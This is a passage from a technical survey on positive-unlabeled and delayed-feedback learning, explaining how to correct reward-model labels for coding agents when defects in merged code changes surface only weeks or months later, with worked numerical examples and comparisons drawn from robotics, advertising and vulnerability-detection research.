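Suppose a team trains an ordinary classifier to tell the changes it has found defective from all the others. The output g(x) estimates the probability that the team has already found a defect in a change with features x. This is lower than p(x), the probability that the change is defective, because some defects are still hidden. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to convert one into the other. They assume that the labeling propensity, here q, is the same for every defective change whatever its features, and call this "selected completely at random". Then

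g(x) = q p(x), so p(x) = g(x)/q

In the example of 1,000 merged changes, q is 0.208 at 14 days, so dividing a g(x) of 4.2% by q gives a defect probability of about 20%. Dividing by a constant doesn't alter the order of the changes, so a team that only wants to rank them can skip the correction.

To estimate q, Elkan and Noto average g(x) over known positives held out of training. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, this gave 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. But the estimator assumes that the features of a known positive leave no doubt about its class, which is seldom true of code. Suppose the features only split changes into two equal groups, with defect rates of 10% and 30%. Three quarters of the found defects are in the riskier group, so g(x) averages 0.25q over the found defects instead of q. The estimated defect rate is then 80% when the true rate is 20%.

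### A loss for found and clean changes

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, build the correction into the training loss and let q differ between examples. Write L₁ for the loss if a change is defective and L₀ for the loss if it is sound. With the usual log loss, L₁ = −ln p(x) and L₀ = −ln(1 − p(x)), where p(x) is now the model's prediction. Each change contributes one of two amounts:

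- found defective: L₁/q + (1 − 1/q) L₀
- clean so far: L₀

Each found defect stands for 1/q defective changes, of which 1/q − 1 are still hidden. The first term counts all of them as defective. The second term is negative and cancels the hidden ones, which are wrongly counted as sound in the clean group. At 14 days, 1/q is about 4.8, so the 42 found defects count as about 200 defective changes and minus 158 sound ones. Adding the 958 clean changes gives 800 sound changes, the correct number.

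Suppose the model predicts a 20% defect probability for both a found defect and a clean change, each 14 days old. L₁ is 1.61 and L₀ is 0.22. The clean change contributes 0.22, and the found defect contributes 4.8 × 1.61 − 3.8 × 0.22, or 6.9. At 180 days, when q is 0.95, the same found defect would contribute only 1.7 because it would stand for about 1.05 defects instead of 4.8.

The loss is unbiased, which means that on average it equals the loss the team would calculate if it knew every true label. A team finds a defective change with probability q, so the expected contribution of that change is

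q (L₁/q + (1 − 1/q) L₀) + (1 − q) L₀ = L₁

A sound change always contributes L₀.

### When the loss goes below zero

The negative term causes problems in large networks. A network that can memorize its training data can push its prediction for every found defect toward 100%, which makes L₀ very large. If the prediction for a 14-day-old found defect reaches 99.9%, that one change contributes −26 to the loss. The network can keep lowering its loss this way without learning anything about other changes.

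Kiryo, Niu and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017). They trained a network to separate even digits from odd ones using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The training loss fell below zero while the loss on test digits rose.

Their remedy uses the fact that the true loss on negative examples can't be negative. Kiryo and colleagues assume a constant propensity and a known class prior. With a separate q for each change, their loss becomes

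sum of L₁/q over found defects + max(0, sum of L₀ over all changes − sum of L₀/q over found defects)

The expression after the zero estimates the loss on sound changes. If it falls too far below zero in a training batch, the algorithm takes a step that pushes it back up. On the digits, this non-negative version ended with the lowest test loss. Its loss estimate has a small upward bias, which shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

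Rare defects make the batch calculation unstable. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured a 4.5% rate of verified fixes. If the same share of changes have a known defect, 23% of random batches of 32 changes contain no known defects. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) proposes a non-negative loss for rare positives that are hard to tell from negatives.

### Estimating the class prior

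A team that doesn't know q can calculate it by dividing the share of changes found defective by the class prior, which here is the eventual defect rate π. But as Bekker and Davis note, PU data alone don't determine π either, for the same reason that early data don't determine it in the mixture cure model.

Most estimators get around this by assuming that some recognizable group of examples is entirely positive, so the share of that group with a label equals q. TIcE uses a decision tree to search for the group with the highest share of labeled examples. Bekker and Davis report that TIcE and a kernel method, KM2, were the most accurate in a comparison on 11 datasets, though KM2 was too slow to use on more than small subsets. The comparison used labels chosen at random, which favors all these methods.

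Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, propose an estimator for data with many features, called Best Bin Estimation. A classifier scores every change. For each possible threshold, the estimator divides the share of all changes above the threshold by the share of found defects above it, and it keeps the lowest ratio. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this estimator to train a model on preferences. If the found defects are typical of all defects, the ratio is

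π + (1 − π) × (share of sound changes above the threshold / share of defective changes above it)

This equals π only if no sound change scores above the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 200 defective changes and 5 of the 800 sound ones score above it. That group contains 2.5% of all changes and 10% of the defects, so the estimate is 25% instead of the true 20%.

Merged code may have no group that is entirely defective, because tests and reviewers remove most obviously broken changes. The estimate would then be too high. It can also be too low if recognizable defects are found first. If the same group contained 20% of the found defects, the estimate would be 12.5%.

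An older approach estimates the class prior, the share of positives in the data, by scaling the distribution of known positives until it best matches the distribution of all the data. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) shows that this consistently overestimates the prior, and corrects the bias by penalizing matches in which the scaled distribution exceeds the overall one. For code, auditing a random sample of clean changes seems more reliable than any of these estimators because it doesn't depend on finding a purely defective group.

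### Two cohorts, one defect rate

A constant propensity implies that the found defects have the same distribution of features as all defects. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls this unlikely in many situations. It is certainly false for a dataset that mixes old and new changes.

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes that are 14 days old, all by its newest model, and 1,000 that are 180 days old, all by an earlier model. Both models have a true defect rate of 20%, and discovery follows the same curve as before, so the propensities are 0.208 for the newer changes and 0.950 for the older ones. The team has found about 232 of the 400 defects, so even a perfect estimate of a single propensity for all the changes would be 0.579.

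| Age | Defects found | Estimated defect rate, q = 0.579 | Estimated defect rate, q for each age | Chance that a clean change is defective, q = 0.579 | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 | 7% | 20% | 3.2% | 16.5% |
| 180 days | 190 | 33% | 20% | 17.0% | 1.2% |

The overall estimate is correct because 7% and 33% average to 20%. But the newest model's changes look by far the safest only because they are the newest. The estimates for clean changes are even worse, since they make a change look riskier after six months without a failure than after two weeks. The newest model would still look safer even if as many as 91% of its changes were defective.

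A classifier makes this error only if its features reveal a change's age. Removing the date is unlikely to be enough, because a reward model that reads code can probably recognize an older model's code by its style or library versions. The reward model would then learn to prefer whatever the newest model does, including its mistakes.

### The discovery curve as a propensity

The remedy is to replace the constant q with F(t given x), the probability that, if a change with features x is defective, a team has found the defect by the time the change reaches age t. For the two cohorts, dividing 42 by 0.208 and 190 by 0.950 gives about 200 defects per 1,000 changes in both.

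This substitution joins PU learning to the delayed-feedback model. Since F = 1 − S, the probability that a change is still clean is 1 − pF, or 1 − p + pS, which is the term for a clean change in Chapelle's model. Elkan and Noto also have a formula for the probability that an unlabeled example is positive, and it turns into the earlier expression pS/(1 − p + pS). The terms for a found defect differ by one factor. If f(d) is the density of the discovery delay d, then

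p f(d) = p F(t) × f(d)/F(t)

The left side is the delayed-feedback term, and pF(t) is its PU counterpart. The remaining factor, f(d)/F(t), is the density of the delay among defects discovered by age t, which is the earlier correction for right truncation. PU learning therefore uses only whether a defect was discovered, while the delayed-feedback model also uses when. A team can estimate F from dated discoveries and then train any network with the propensity-weighted loss.

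In F(t given x), t is the time from merge to the team's last check, even for a defect that surfaced long before that check. For example, a change that merged 180 days before the last check and failed on day 3 has a propensity of F(180), or 0.95, so it counts as 1/0.95, or about 1.05, defective changes. Wrongly using F(3), which is 0.05, would make it count as 20.

Very young changes get extreme weights even when the weights are calculated correctly. A change that is now one day old and already has a known defect counts as 60 defective changes. A team can avoid this by leaving out changes below a minimum age, as long as it leaves out those with known defects as well as the clean ones.

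Underestimating F biases the estimated defect rate more than overestimating it. In the earlier example, where the true mean delay is 60 days, assuming 30 days makes the estimate at 14 days nine percentage points too low, while assuming 120 days makes it 18 points too high. Bekker and colleagues likewise expect more bias from propensities that are too low.

Because a model can't learn F and p from the same features without further assumptions, they suggest letting the propensity depend on only some of the features. If those features take only a few values, a team can group the data by them and treat the propensity as constant within each group. For code, the groups could be bands of age and usage. Age is especially useful because it raises the chance that a defect has been discovered but can't make a sound change defective. However, comparing age groups also means comparing the models that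 wrote the changes, unless the team follows the same changes as they get older.

### PU learning in robotics

PU methods entered reward learning through robotics, where the known class is success. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, built on generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from the agent's own attempts and rewards the agent for looking like the expert. This works while the agent is failing. Once the agent starts to succeed, the classifier is still trained to label its successes as negative, and may do so using irrelevant details such as lighting. Xu and Denil instead treat the agent's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures and train the classifier with the non-negative loss. Their method beat a strong version of the original by a large margin on a standard benchmark and two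 simulated manipulation tasks.

They also use PU learning to limit errors in a reward model trained on human ratings. Such a model can vastly overestimate the reward in situations unlike those people have rated, and an agent will seek out those situations. A second classifier is trained with the rated situations as its known class and the agent's experience as unlabeled data. The agent gets no reward where this classifier predicts that the reward model is unreliable.

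Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on stored data in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. Their method, ORIL, learns a reward from a few demonstrations and many unlabeled episodes, scores every episode with it and then trains a policy without interacting further with the environment. They had 8,000 episodes for each of four simulated robot-arm tasks, and about a quarter of the episodes were successful. They picked one in 16 of the successes at random as demonstrations. The table shows average returns on two of the tasks, Slide and Stack Banana.

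| Reward used in training | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for all other episodes | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without PU correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with PU correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The naive rule, shown in the first row, did badly on Slide. Most of the improvement there came from learning a reward at all, but the PU correction closed about 30% of the remaining gap to the true reward on Slide and 37% on Stack Banana. Żołna and colleagues trained the reward model on only half of the unlabeled episodes to keep it from memorizing the data it would later score. A team that scores its own old code changes could also train on only half of the unlabeled ones.

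Choosing demonstrations at random makes the propensity constant by design, so ORIL's results don't show how well PU learning works when some successes are much more likely to be labeled than others.

### ImplicitRM and the four groups

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop the constant. They train reward models for chatbots on signs of approval such as copying a response. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy part of a casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. Their method, ImplicitRM, therefore treats whether the user likes a response and whether the user is inclined to act as two unknowns for each response.

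| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the response | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Dislikes the response | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates the probability that the user likes a response, and the other estimates the probability that the user is inclined to act. For every uncopied response, ImplicitRM uses these estimates to calculate the probabilities that the user liked it but wasn't inclined to act, was inclined to act but didn't like it, or neither. If the estimates are 60% for liking and 30% for inclination, the probability of no copy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 82%. The probability that the user liked the uncopied response is then 0.6 × 0.7/0.82, or 51%. The preference network trains on the response as 51% liked and 49% disliked, the other network trains on the matching probabilities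 for inclination, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. This is close to the EM procedure for the mixture cure model.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated feedback. They converted the explicit ratings in three public datasets to liked or disliked, then gave each response a chance of user action that depended on its true rating. A liked response counted as copied only if the simulated user acted, and all other responses were unlabeled. The test data kept the true ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that a reward model explains.

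| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied counts as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Non-negative PU loss | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On the first two datasets, even the ordinary non-negative loss provides most of the gain over the naive rule, and ImplicitRM had a larger mean absolute error than some competitors. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive rule was larger when users acted less often. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses led to a copy and 0.10 when 90% did. Two-week-old code has a propensity of 0.208, near the low end of that range, where the correction matters most.

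The better reward models also produced better policies when Wang and colleagues used them to train two language models to avoid harmful output. The larger model's HarmBench safety score was 0.838 with the naive reward, 0.906 with the best competing method and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. This is the most direct evidence here that a PU-corrected reward can improve a language model, although the copying decisions did not come from real users.

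Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the probabilities come from the two networks being trained. Swapping the two networks' outputs leaves the combined loss unchanged, so the data on copying determine at most the product of preference and inclination. If half of users like a response and all of those users copy it, the copying data would be the same as if everyone liked it and half copied it. Bekker and colleagues warned about losses that take their weights from the model's own predictions, since predicting "positive" for every example makes such a loss zero. The simulated results suggest that training can avoid this outcome, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

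For merged code, the known class has the opposite meaning.

| | Chatbot responses | Merged changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed event | A user copies the response | A team finds a defect |
| Known class | Liked | Defective |
| Reward for the known class | High | Low |
| Naive label for the rest | Disliked | Sound |
| Resulting error | Too little reward for good responses that nobody copied | Too much reward for defects that nobody has found |

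ImplicitRM's preference network would therefore estimate the probability of a defect, and the reward would have to fall as that probability rises. The other network would estimate the probability of discovery, but a team can use F(t given x) for this instead of learning it from the text alone. ImplicitRM has no variable for age because it treats a missing copy as final.

Both settings also assume that the observed event is reliable. Wang and colleagues name accidental clicks as a limitation. For code, the equivalent is a revert made for a reason other than a defect, and PU learning multiplies that error. At 14 days, one such revert adds 4.8 defective changes to the training data.

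### What PU methods found in vulnerable code

Security researchers have tried PU learning on code because they can usually confirm a reported vulnerability but can seldom show that other code has none. In *When Less is Enough*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a detector called PILOT. It first picks the unlabeled functions that look least like known vulnerabilities and treats them as safe. It then trains on these and gradually adds other functions it can classify with confidence.

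They kept the labels of a random 30% of the vulnerable functions in each training set and hid the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall, as percentages. The second column gives the approximate F1 score for flagging every function, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

| Dataset | Flag everything | Unbiased PU loss | Non-negative PU loss | PILOT | PILOT with all labels |
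|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg and QEMU | 62 | 38.7 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 63.5 |
| Reveal | 17 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 43.8 | 61.6 |
| 348 GitHub projects | 10 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 29.6 | 39.5 |

PILOT clearly beats the two standard PU losses, which do no better on the GitHub projects than flagging every function as vulnerable. On FFmpeg and QEMU, no PU method does as well as flagging every function. When Wen and colleagues checked 200 functions on which PILOT disagreed with the dataset, they found 23 labeling errors. All 23 were empty or unimplemented functions, so they give little evidence about whether PILOT can find hidden vulnerabilities.

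Here too, hiding labels at random makes the propensity constant. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, studied labels that were missing for natural reasons. They spent about 100 hours tracing vulnerabilities through 22 releases of the Firefox browser. Developers had reported 443 vulnerabilities in time to label the release in question. Another 1,341 were already in the code but were discovered only later, and developers had fixed another 474 without a public advisory. So only about 20% of the known vulnerabilities would have had a label at training time, and the true share is lower because some vulnerabilities are still unknown.

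The hidden vulnerabilities were not a random sample. They were unusually common in the folders for media and for communication between processes. The average time they stayed hidden also differed by type, ranging from 26 days for improper input validation to 246 days for use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released. If delays were exponentially distributed with those averages, teams would discover 97% of the input-validation errors within 90 days but only 31% of the use-after-free errors. A reward model that used one discovery curve for both would penalize input-validation errors about three times as heavily as use-after-free errors.

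Croft and colleagues then compared several corrections by training on one release and testing on a later one.

| Training method | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled files count as safe | 0.704 | 2.7% |
| Elkan and Noto's constant | 0.733 | 2.9% |
| Two-stage learning | 0.773 | 3.0% |
| Later-discovered labels included | 0.886 | 10.0% |

The gain from the constant wasn't statistically significant, and dividing every score by the same number can't change an AUC anyway. The difference probably comes from the data that the method sets aside or from tuning. Two-stage learning, which resembles PILOT, improved the AUC significantly and closed 38% of the gap to a model given the later discoveries. But about 97% of the files it flagged had no known vulnerability. Some may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities, so the true precision could be higher.

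## Labels that change after training has begun

The methods so far use a fixed set of labels. When a system keeps training, its labels can change because people continue to find defects in code changes it has already trained on. A team can wait to label each code change until the label is unlikely to be revised, or label it immediately and correct the label later if needed.

### Ninety days in a queue

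Defect-prediction researchers call the delay between a change and its label *verification latency*. In *IRJIT*, Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022) describe a tool that classifies a new commit by a majority vote of the labels on the most similar past commits. To handle this latency, IRJIT first puts each commit in a queue. If someone links a defect to the commit within 90 days, IRJIT immediately files it as buggy. Otherwise, IRJIT files it as clean after 90 days. If a defect turns up later, IRJIT switches the label and files the commit again.

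The 90 days come from Cabral and colleagues. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes them as seeing this period as a good trade-off between correct labels and *concept drift* (changes over time in the data that a model has to predict). But in a project whose median discovery delay is close to 90 days, about half of the defects would first enter the training data labeled clean.

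The queue also skews the training data toward failures, because it releases defects immediately but holds clean changes for 90 days. In the example of 1,000 merged changes, the training data on day 89 would contain 155 buggy changes and no clean ones. Holding known defects for the same 90 days avoids this.

### What dormant defects do to a classifier

Falessi and colleagues measured how defects still undiscovered when training starts affect defect classifiers. For each of their 19 Apache projects, they trained 15 classifiers on the same releases twice, once with the labels known at the end of the training period and once with the labels known at the end of the project. They tested both versions on the later labels. Training on the early labels cut median recall by about 90%, while precision didn't change significantly.

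The table shows how their remedy, dropping only the recent clean labels, changed each measure on average compared with removing nothing.

| Recent releases stripped of clean labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17% | +41% | +33% | +3% |
| 2 | −1% | +67% | +37% | +3% |
| 3 | −27% | +45% | +7% | +2% |
| 4 | −39% | +29% | +9% | 0% |

The recall gain from removing one release is larger here than the 30% in the paper's summary. AUC hardly changed, which suggests that the classifiers mainly flagged more code and ranked it only slightly better. A reward model that only has to rank changes might therefore gain little from this remedy.

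The one-sided removal probably contributes to the decline after two releases, along with the smaller and older training sets, because it makes defects look more common than they are and so causes more false alarms.

In *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data*, a previous version of the study, Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi (2020) found that tests on early labels also rarely identified the best classifier. To keep undiscovered defects to about 1% in their own test data, they had to discard many recent releases, including 18 of the Storm project's 36.

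### Every change enters as clean

Twitter's live ad experiments produced a new model every ten minutes, so Ktena and colleagues labeled each ad before knowing whether the user would click. In their *fake negative* stream, every ad enters the training data as "not clicked" as soon as Twitter shows it. If the user clicks, the ad enters again as "clicked", and the first copy stays in the data. For code, every merged change would enter as clean, and a change with a failure event would enter again as defective.

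The extra copies distort the defect rate in a predictable way. If p is the true rate, 1,000 changes produce 1,000 clean copies and 1,000p defective ones. The share of defective copies is therefore

b = p / (1 + p)

Solving for p gives the calibration:

p = b / (1 − b)

With a 20% defect rate, the stream contains 1,000 clean copies and 200 defective ones, so b, the defective share of the stream, is 200/1,200, or 0.167. The calibration formula, b/(1 − b), gives 0.167/0.833, or 0.20, which matches the original defect rate. A team can train an ordinary classifier on the stream and apply this formula to each prediction.

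Ktena and colleagues also built the correction into the loss, with a weight of 1 + p for each positive copy and (1 − p)(1 + p) for each negative one. Since p is unknown, they used the model's current prediction in its place. The weights produced the 55% revenue gain in Twitter's live test, and the calibration produced a 54% gain. On a public dataset from Criteo, however, a simple linear model did no better with the calibration than with the ordinary loss.

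The formula corrects for the extra copies but not for events that haven't happened yet. Fourteen days after a new agent starts, only 42 of its 200 defects have produced a second copy, so b is 42/1,042. The calibration then gives 4.2%, the same estimate as counting every surviving change as correct.

When changes are merged at a steady rate, late events from older examples make up for the events still missing from new ones. This works less well when the rate is growing. If the number of merged changes doubles every 60 days, today's failure events come from a period with fewer merges, and the calibrated defect rate is 11.8% instead of 20%. Even at a steady rate, the late events describe older versions of the agent, and a classifier that can tell the versions apart will still underestimate the newest one's defect rate.

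### Weighting for events still to come

Yasui and colleagues correct for the delay itself. They use the term *feedback shift* for the difference between the labels available today and the final ones, and they multiply each example's loss by

probability of this label in the final data / probability of this label today

In the 1,000-change example at 14 days, a found defect gets a weight of 20%/4.2%, or 4.8, and a clean change gets 80%/95.8%, or 0.835. The 42 found defects then count as 200 and the 958 clean changes as 800. Neither weight is negative, so this loss can't fall below zero, unlike the basic positive-unlabeled loss.

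To estimate the weights, they choose a past date, which they call a *counterfactual deadline*, and compare the labels known then with the labels known now. On June 1, a team using a 90-day deadline would check which code changes merged before March 3 and labeled clean on that date have since proved defective. A model trained on these cases predicts how likely each of today's labels is to change.

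The method assumes that labels have stopped changing by the present, but code defects can take longer to appear. A change that was 14 days old on March 3 is 104 days old on June 1, when 35 of the 200 defects are still hidden. The corrected defect rate would be 16.5%, which is closer to the true 20% than the naive 4.2% but still too low.

Yasui and colleagues found that deadlines between one and seven days worked about equally well on the Criteo data, although Criteo tracks purchases for 30 days. They then ran a 14-day live test on a campaign that counted purchases for a week after the click. The corrected model brought in 31% more purchases at 28% higher cost, mostly because it no longer underestimated the chance of a purchase and so bid higher. In offline tests, campaigns that counted purchases for only one or three days showed no significant gain.

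### A short wait and a second copy

With *elapsed-time sampling*, the system waits for a short observation window before it labels an example, and sends a second copy with a corrected label only if an event arrives after that window. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares this method with several alternatives at the online retailer Alibaba. With a 14-day window, the 1,000 changes would enter the training data as follows.

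| Change | Number | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect found within 14 days | 42 | Defective | None |
| Defect found later | 158 | Clean | Defective |
| Sound | 800 | Clean | None |

*Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) proposes a variant that sends every example again with its final label. This keeps the mix of features the same, but it requires a date after which labels are final, and software teams, unlike advertisers, can't set one.

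Chen and colleagues argue that the earlier methods reweight the first copies labeled negative but wrongly treat them all as true negatives. Their method, DEFUSE, trains an extra model to estimate the chance that a negative label is false, then splits the example between the two labels in that proportion. For a change that is clean at 14 days, that chance is the 16.5% calculated earlier with Bayes' rule.

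DEFUSE also weights the copies so that each change counts equally. A late-discovered defect has two copies, the first weighted 0.158 and the second 1, for a total of 1.158. A sound change or an early-discovered defect has one copy, weighted 1.158. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) likewise trains a second model to correct negative labels.

The table gives the results from Chen and colleagues. A score of 0% matches a model that stopped learning before the test began, and 100% matches one that received every final label immediately. The column headings show how long after a click a purchase still counts.

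| Method | Criteo, 30 days | Criteo, 1 day | Alibaba, 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait, no correction | −108% | 53% | 33% |
| Short wait, second copy, no weights | 35% | 53% | 45% |
| Fake-negative weights | 36% | 33% | 40% |
| Elapsed-time sampling | 46% | 92% | 52% |
| Every example sent again | 39% | 94% | 51% |
| DEFUSE | 52% | 95% | 55% |

When purchases counted for up to 30 days, training on fresh labels without ever correcting them lowered the AUC to 0.810, from 0.831 with no training at all. DEFUSE closed 95% of the gap with a one-day limit but only 52% with the 30-day limit. In a live test at Alibaba, a version of DEFUSE raised the conversion rate by 2.28%. Code is likely to be harder still, because its delays are longer and have no fixed limit.

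These methods also need past delays to predict future ones. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that they often assume a stable pattern of delays, which a sale can disrupt. A new testing tool or a bug-hunting campaign could similarly change how long it takes for code changes to be reverted.

### Several waiting periods at once

Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the Prophet*, compared a range of waiting periods with several corrections on three advertising datasets. The best waiting period did better than the fake-negative methods and the feedback-shift weights. Li and colleagues note that previous work had paid little attention to this simple baseline. They did not test elapsed-time sampling.

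Only their own method, which combines several waiting periods, beat the best single waiting period. On the Criteo data, it predicts separately whether a purchase will happen within 1, 7, 14, 21 or 30 days. Training for each prediction uses only examples at least as old as its period, so none of the labels is wrong. A second model then combines the five predictions to match what a model trained on complete data would have predicted.

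Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpolation*, warn that an ad model that waits seven days for complete labels may be out of date by the time it has them. They say a common workaround at Meta is to predict early purchases from fresh data and add a separate prediction for later ones. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) divides the delay into time windows, makes one prediction for each, and trains on a window without a purchase only after it has fully elapsed. *TWICE* (2026) treats long delays as a problem with two clocks and two windows. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) offers a benchmark for net conversions, and *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) offers one for the value of sales.

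### What waiting costs a coding agent

In the 1,000-change example, a 90-day wait still mislabels 22% of the defective changes, and a 180-day wait mislabels 5%. With either wait, a company that releases new checkpoints several times a day, as Cursor does, gets labels for a model it replaced long ago.

Old data is less of a problem for defect prediction than for training a coding agent. Sahar and colleagues cite evidence that defect prediction models typically lose predictive power after about a year, so a 90-day wait for labels is workable. But training a coding agent changes how it writes code, and a reward model trained only on earlier mistakes may miss new kinds.

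Splitting the delay into periods helps only if a team is careful about what it borrows from older models. Suppose it wants to know what share of a new agent's changes will have a known defect by day 90. It could use the new agent's changes for the first 14 days and an older agent's changes for the rest:

found by day 90 = found by day 14 + still clean at day 14 × share of those found between days 14 and 90

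If both agents have a 20% defect rate, this gives 4.2% + 95.8% × 11.9%, or 15.5%, which is correct. If the new agent's defect rate is only 10%, its first 14 days show 2.1% and the formula gives 2.1% + 97.9% × 11.9%, or 13.7%, but the true figure is 7.8%. The reward would not reflect most of the improvement because the 11.9% still comes from the old agent.

Borrowing the discovery curve works better. In the older changes, 20.8% of defects surface within 14 days, and dividing 2.1% by 20.8% gives the correct defect rate of 10%. With 1,000 changes, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. This method still assumes that the new agent's defects are as easy to find as the old agent's, but not that the two agents make equally many.

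### Keeping a history of labels

The event record described earlier stores what happened to each change, but a system that corrects its labels also has to record which labels it has already trained on. The following procedure covers both.

1. Add a new row whenever a label changes, and keep the old row. Each row should contain the change, the label or estimated defect probability, the date of the last check, the labeling method and a link to the evidence.
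2. Save a list of the rows used to train each checkpoint.
3. Give each defect in each change a single key. A revert, a bug report and a fix for the same defect should all share it.
4. Look up the key before sending a correction to training. If the system has already trained on that defect, log the new event without training on it again.
5. Either retrain from scratch on the newest row for each change, or continue training with second copies and a correction designed for them. Don't mix the two.

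The record should include the labeling method because different methods can label the same history differently. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, used three automated methods to find security fixes in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Only 16 commits appeared in the results of both a method based on strict rules and one based on a language model, while each of these methods found more than 100 that neither of the other two did. Two methods for tracing a fix back to its cause also traced the same vulnerability to different commits. Switching methods can therefore change a label from defective to clean even though the code hasn't changed.

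The keys prevent a single defect from counting twice. Without them, if every defect in the example led to both a revert and a fix, the fake-negative stream would contain 400 defective copies instead of 200, and the calibrated defect rate would be 40%. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a coding agent memory system. Each piece of feedback has an *idempotence key*, and if the key already exists, the system records the link without learning from the feedback.

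The b/(1 − b) calibration is correct only when the dataset includes second copies. If the true defect rate is 20%, a team that keeps one row per change and still applies the calibration will estimate 25%, while a team that uses second copies without it will estimate 16.7%.

For most software teams, retraining the reward model from scratch is probably the better choice. Ktena and colleagues had 668 million training examples in their offline tests alone, so frequent retraining would take a lot of computation. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study of verified fixes had 4,505 agent merges. With that little data, a team can recalculate every weight from the current labels each time it retrains and avoid second copies.

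### What a team can undo

IRJIT looks up its labels each time it makes a prediction, so correcting a label removes the mistake completely. But by the time a label is corrected, a neural network trained on it has already changed its weights, and every later update builds on those weights.

Suppose a network gives a change a 20% chance of being defective, and the change does have a hidden defect. Training on the label "clean" lowers the network's log-odds of a defect by 0.2 units, where the learning rate sets the size of a unit. Training on the correct label, "defective", would have raised the log-odds by 0.8 units. If the network trains on the clean label and then immediately on the defective one, the log-odds rise by about 0.6 units overall, so the wrong label cancels about a quarter of the correct label's effect.

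One of the losses that Ktena and colleagues tested is designed to reverse the earlier negative step when a positive copy arrives, in addition to taking the usual positive step. In the example, the score rises by 0.8 for the positive label and 0.2 for the reversal, so the net effect is 0.8, as if the wrong label had never been there. But the reversal is exact only if the prediction hasn't changed in the meantime. If two months of other training have raised the prediction to 60%, the reversal adds 0.6, although the negative step subtracted only 0.2. In Twitter's live test, this loss diverged within two days, though Ktena and colleagues don't attribute the failure to this mismatch.

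*Influence functions* are another way to approximate, without retraining, how a model's weights would differ if one training example had been different. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) applies them to late labels in advertising. The estimate is most reliable for small changes to a model that has finished training, so it suits a few corrections better than a steady flow of them.

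A team can fully correct a reward model by going back to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the wrong label and retraining from there with the current labels. This requires storing checkpoints and label histories for as long as defects take to surface, which can be years.

Correcting the reward model doesn't correct a policy already trained on its old scores. The team can train the policy further with the new reward model, or return to an older policy and lose everything it has learned since. It can't replay the original training with corrected rewards, because each update affected what code the policy wrote next. Different rewards would have led it to write different changes, and nobody knows which would have failed.

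## Computing a reward for the policy from unfinished observations

Even with corrected labels, a team must choose a reward for each change whose outcome is still unknown. In the example of 1,000 merged changes, 42 of the 200 defects have surfaced after 14 days, and the other 958 changes still look clean. The average reward should be 0.80, the true success rate. Sound changes should also earn much more than defective ones, because the policy learns from that difference.

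### A probability or a debiased score

One option is to reward each change with the estimated probability that it is sound. A change known to be defective gets 0. A change still clean at 14 days gets 0.835, because it has a 16.5% chance of being defective. With 95.8% of changes clean at 14 days, the average reward is 0.958 × 0.835, or 0.80.

Feng, Shi and colleagues use a similar reward in *Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine*. Their motivating example is a phone app that sends messages to medical interns to keep their mood high for at least a set part of each week. Because some interns drop out, the method first estimates the probability of reaching that threshold from censored data, using a Cox model or a similar hazard model. It then uses the logarithm of that probability as the reward for standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They report that in simulations this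 method reached the threshold more often than existing methods.

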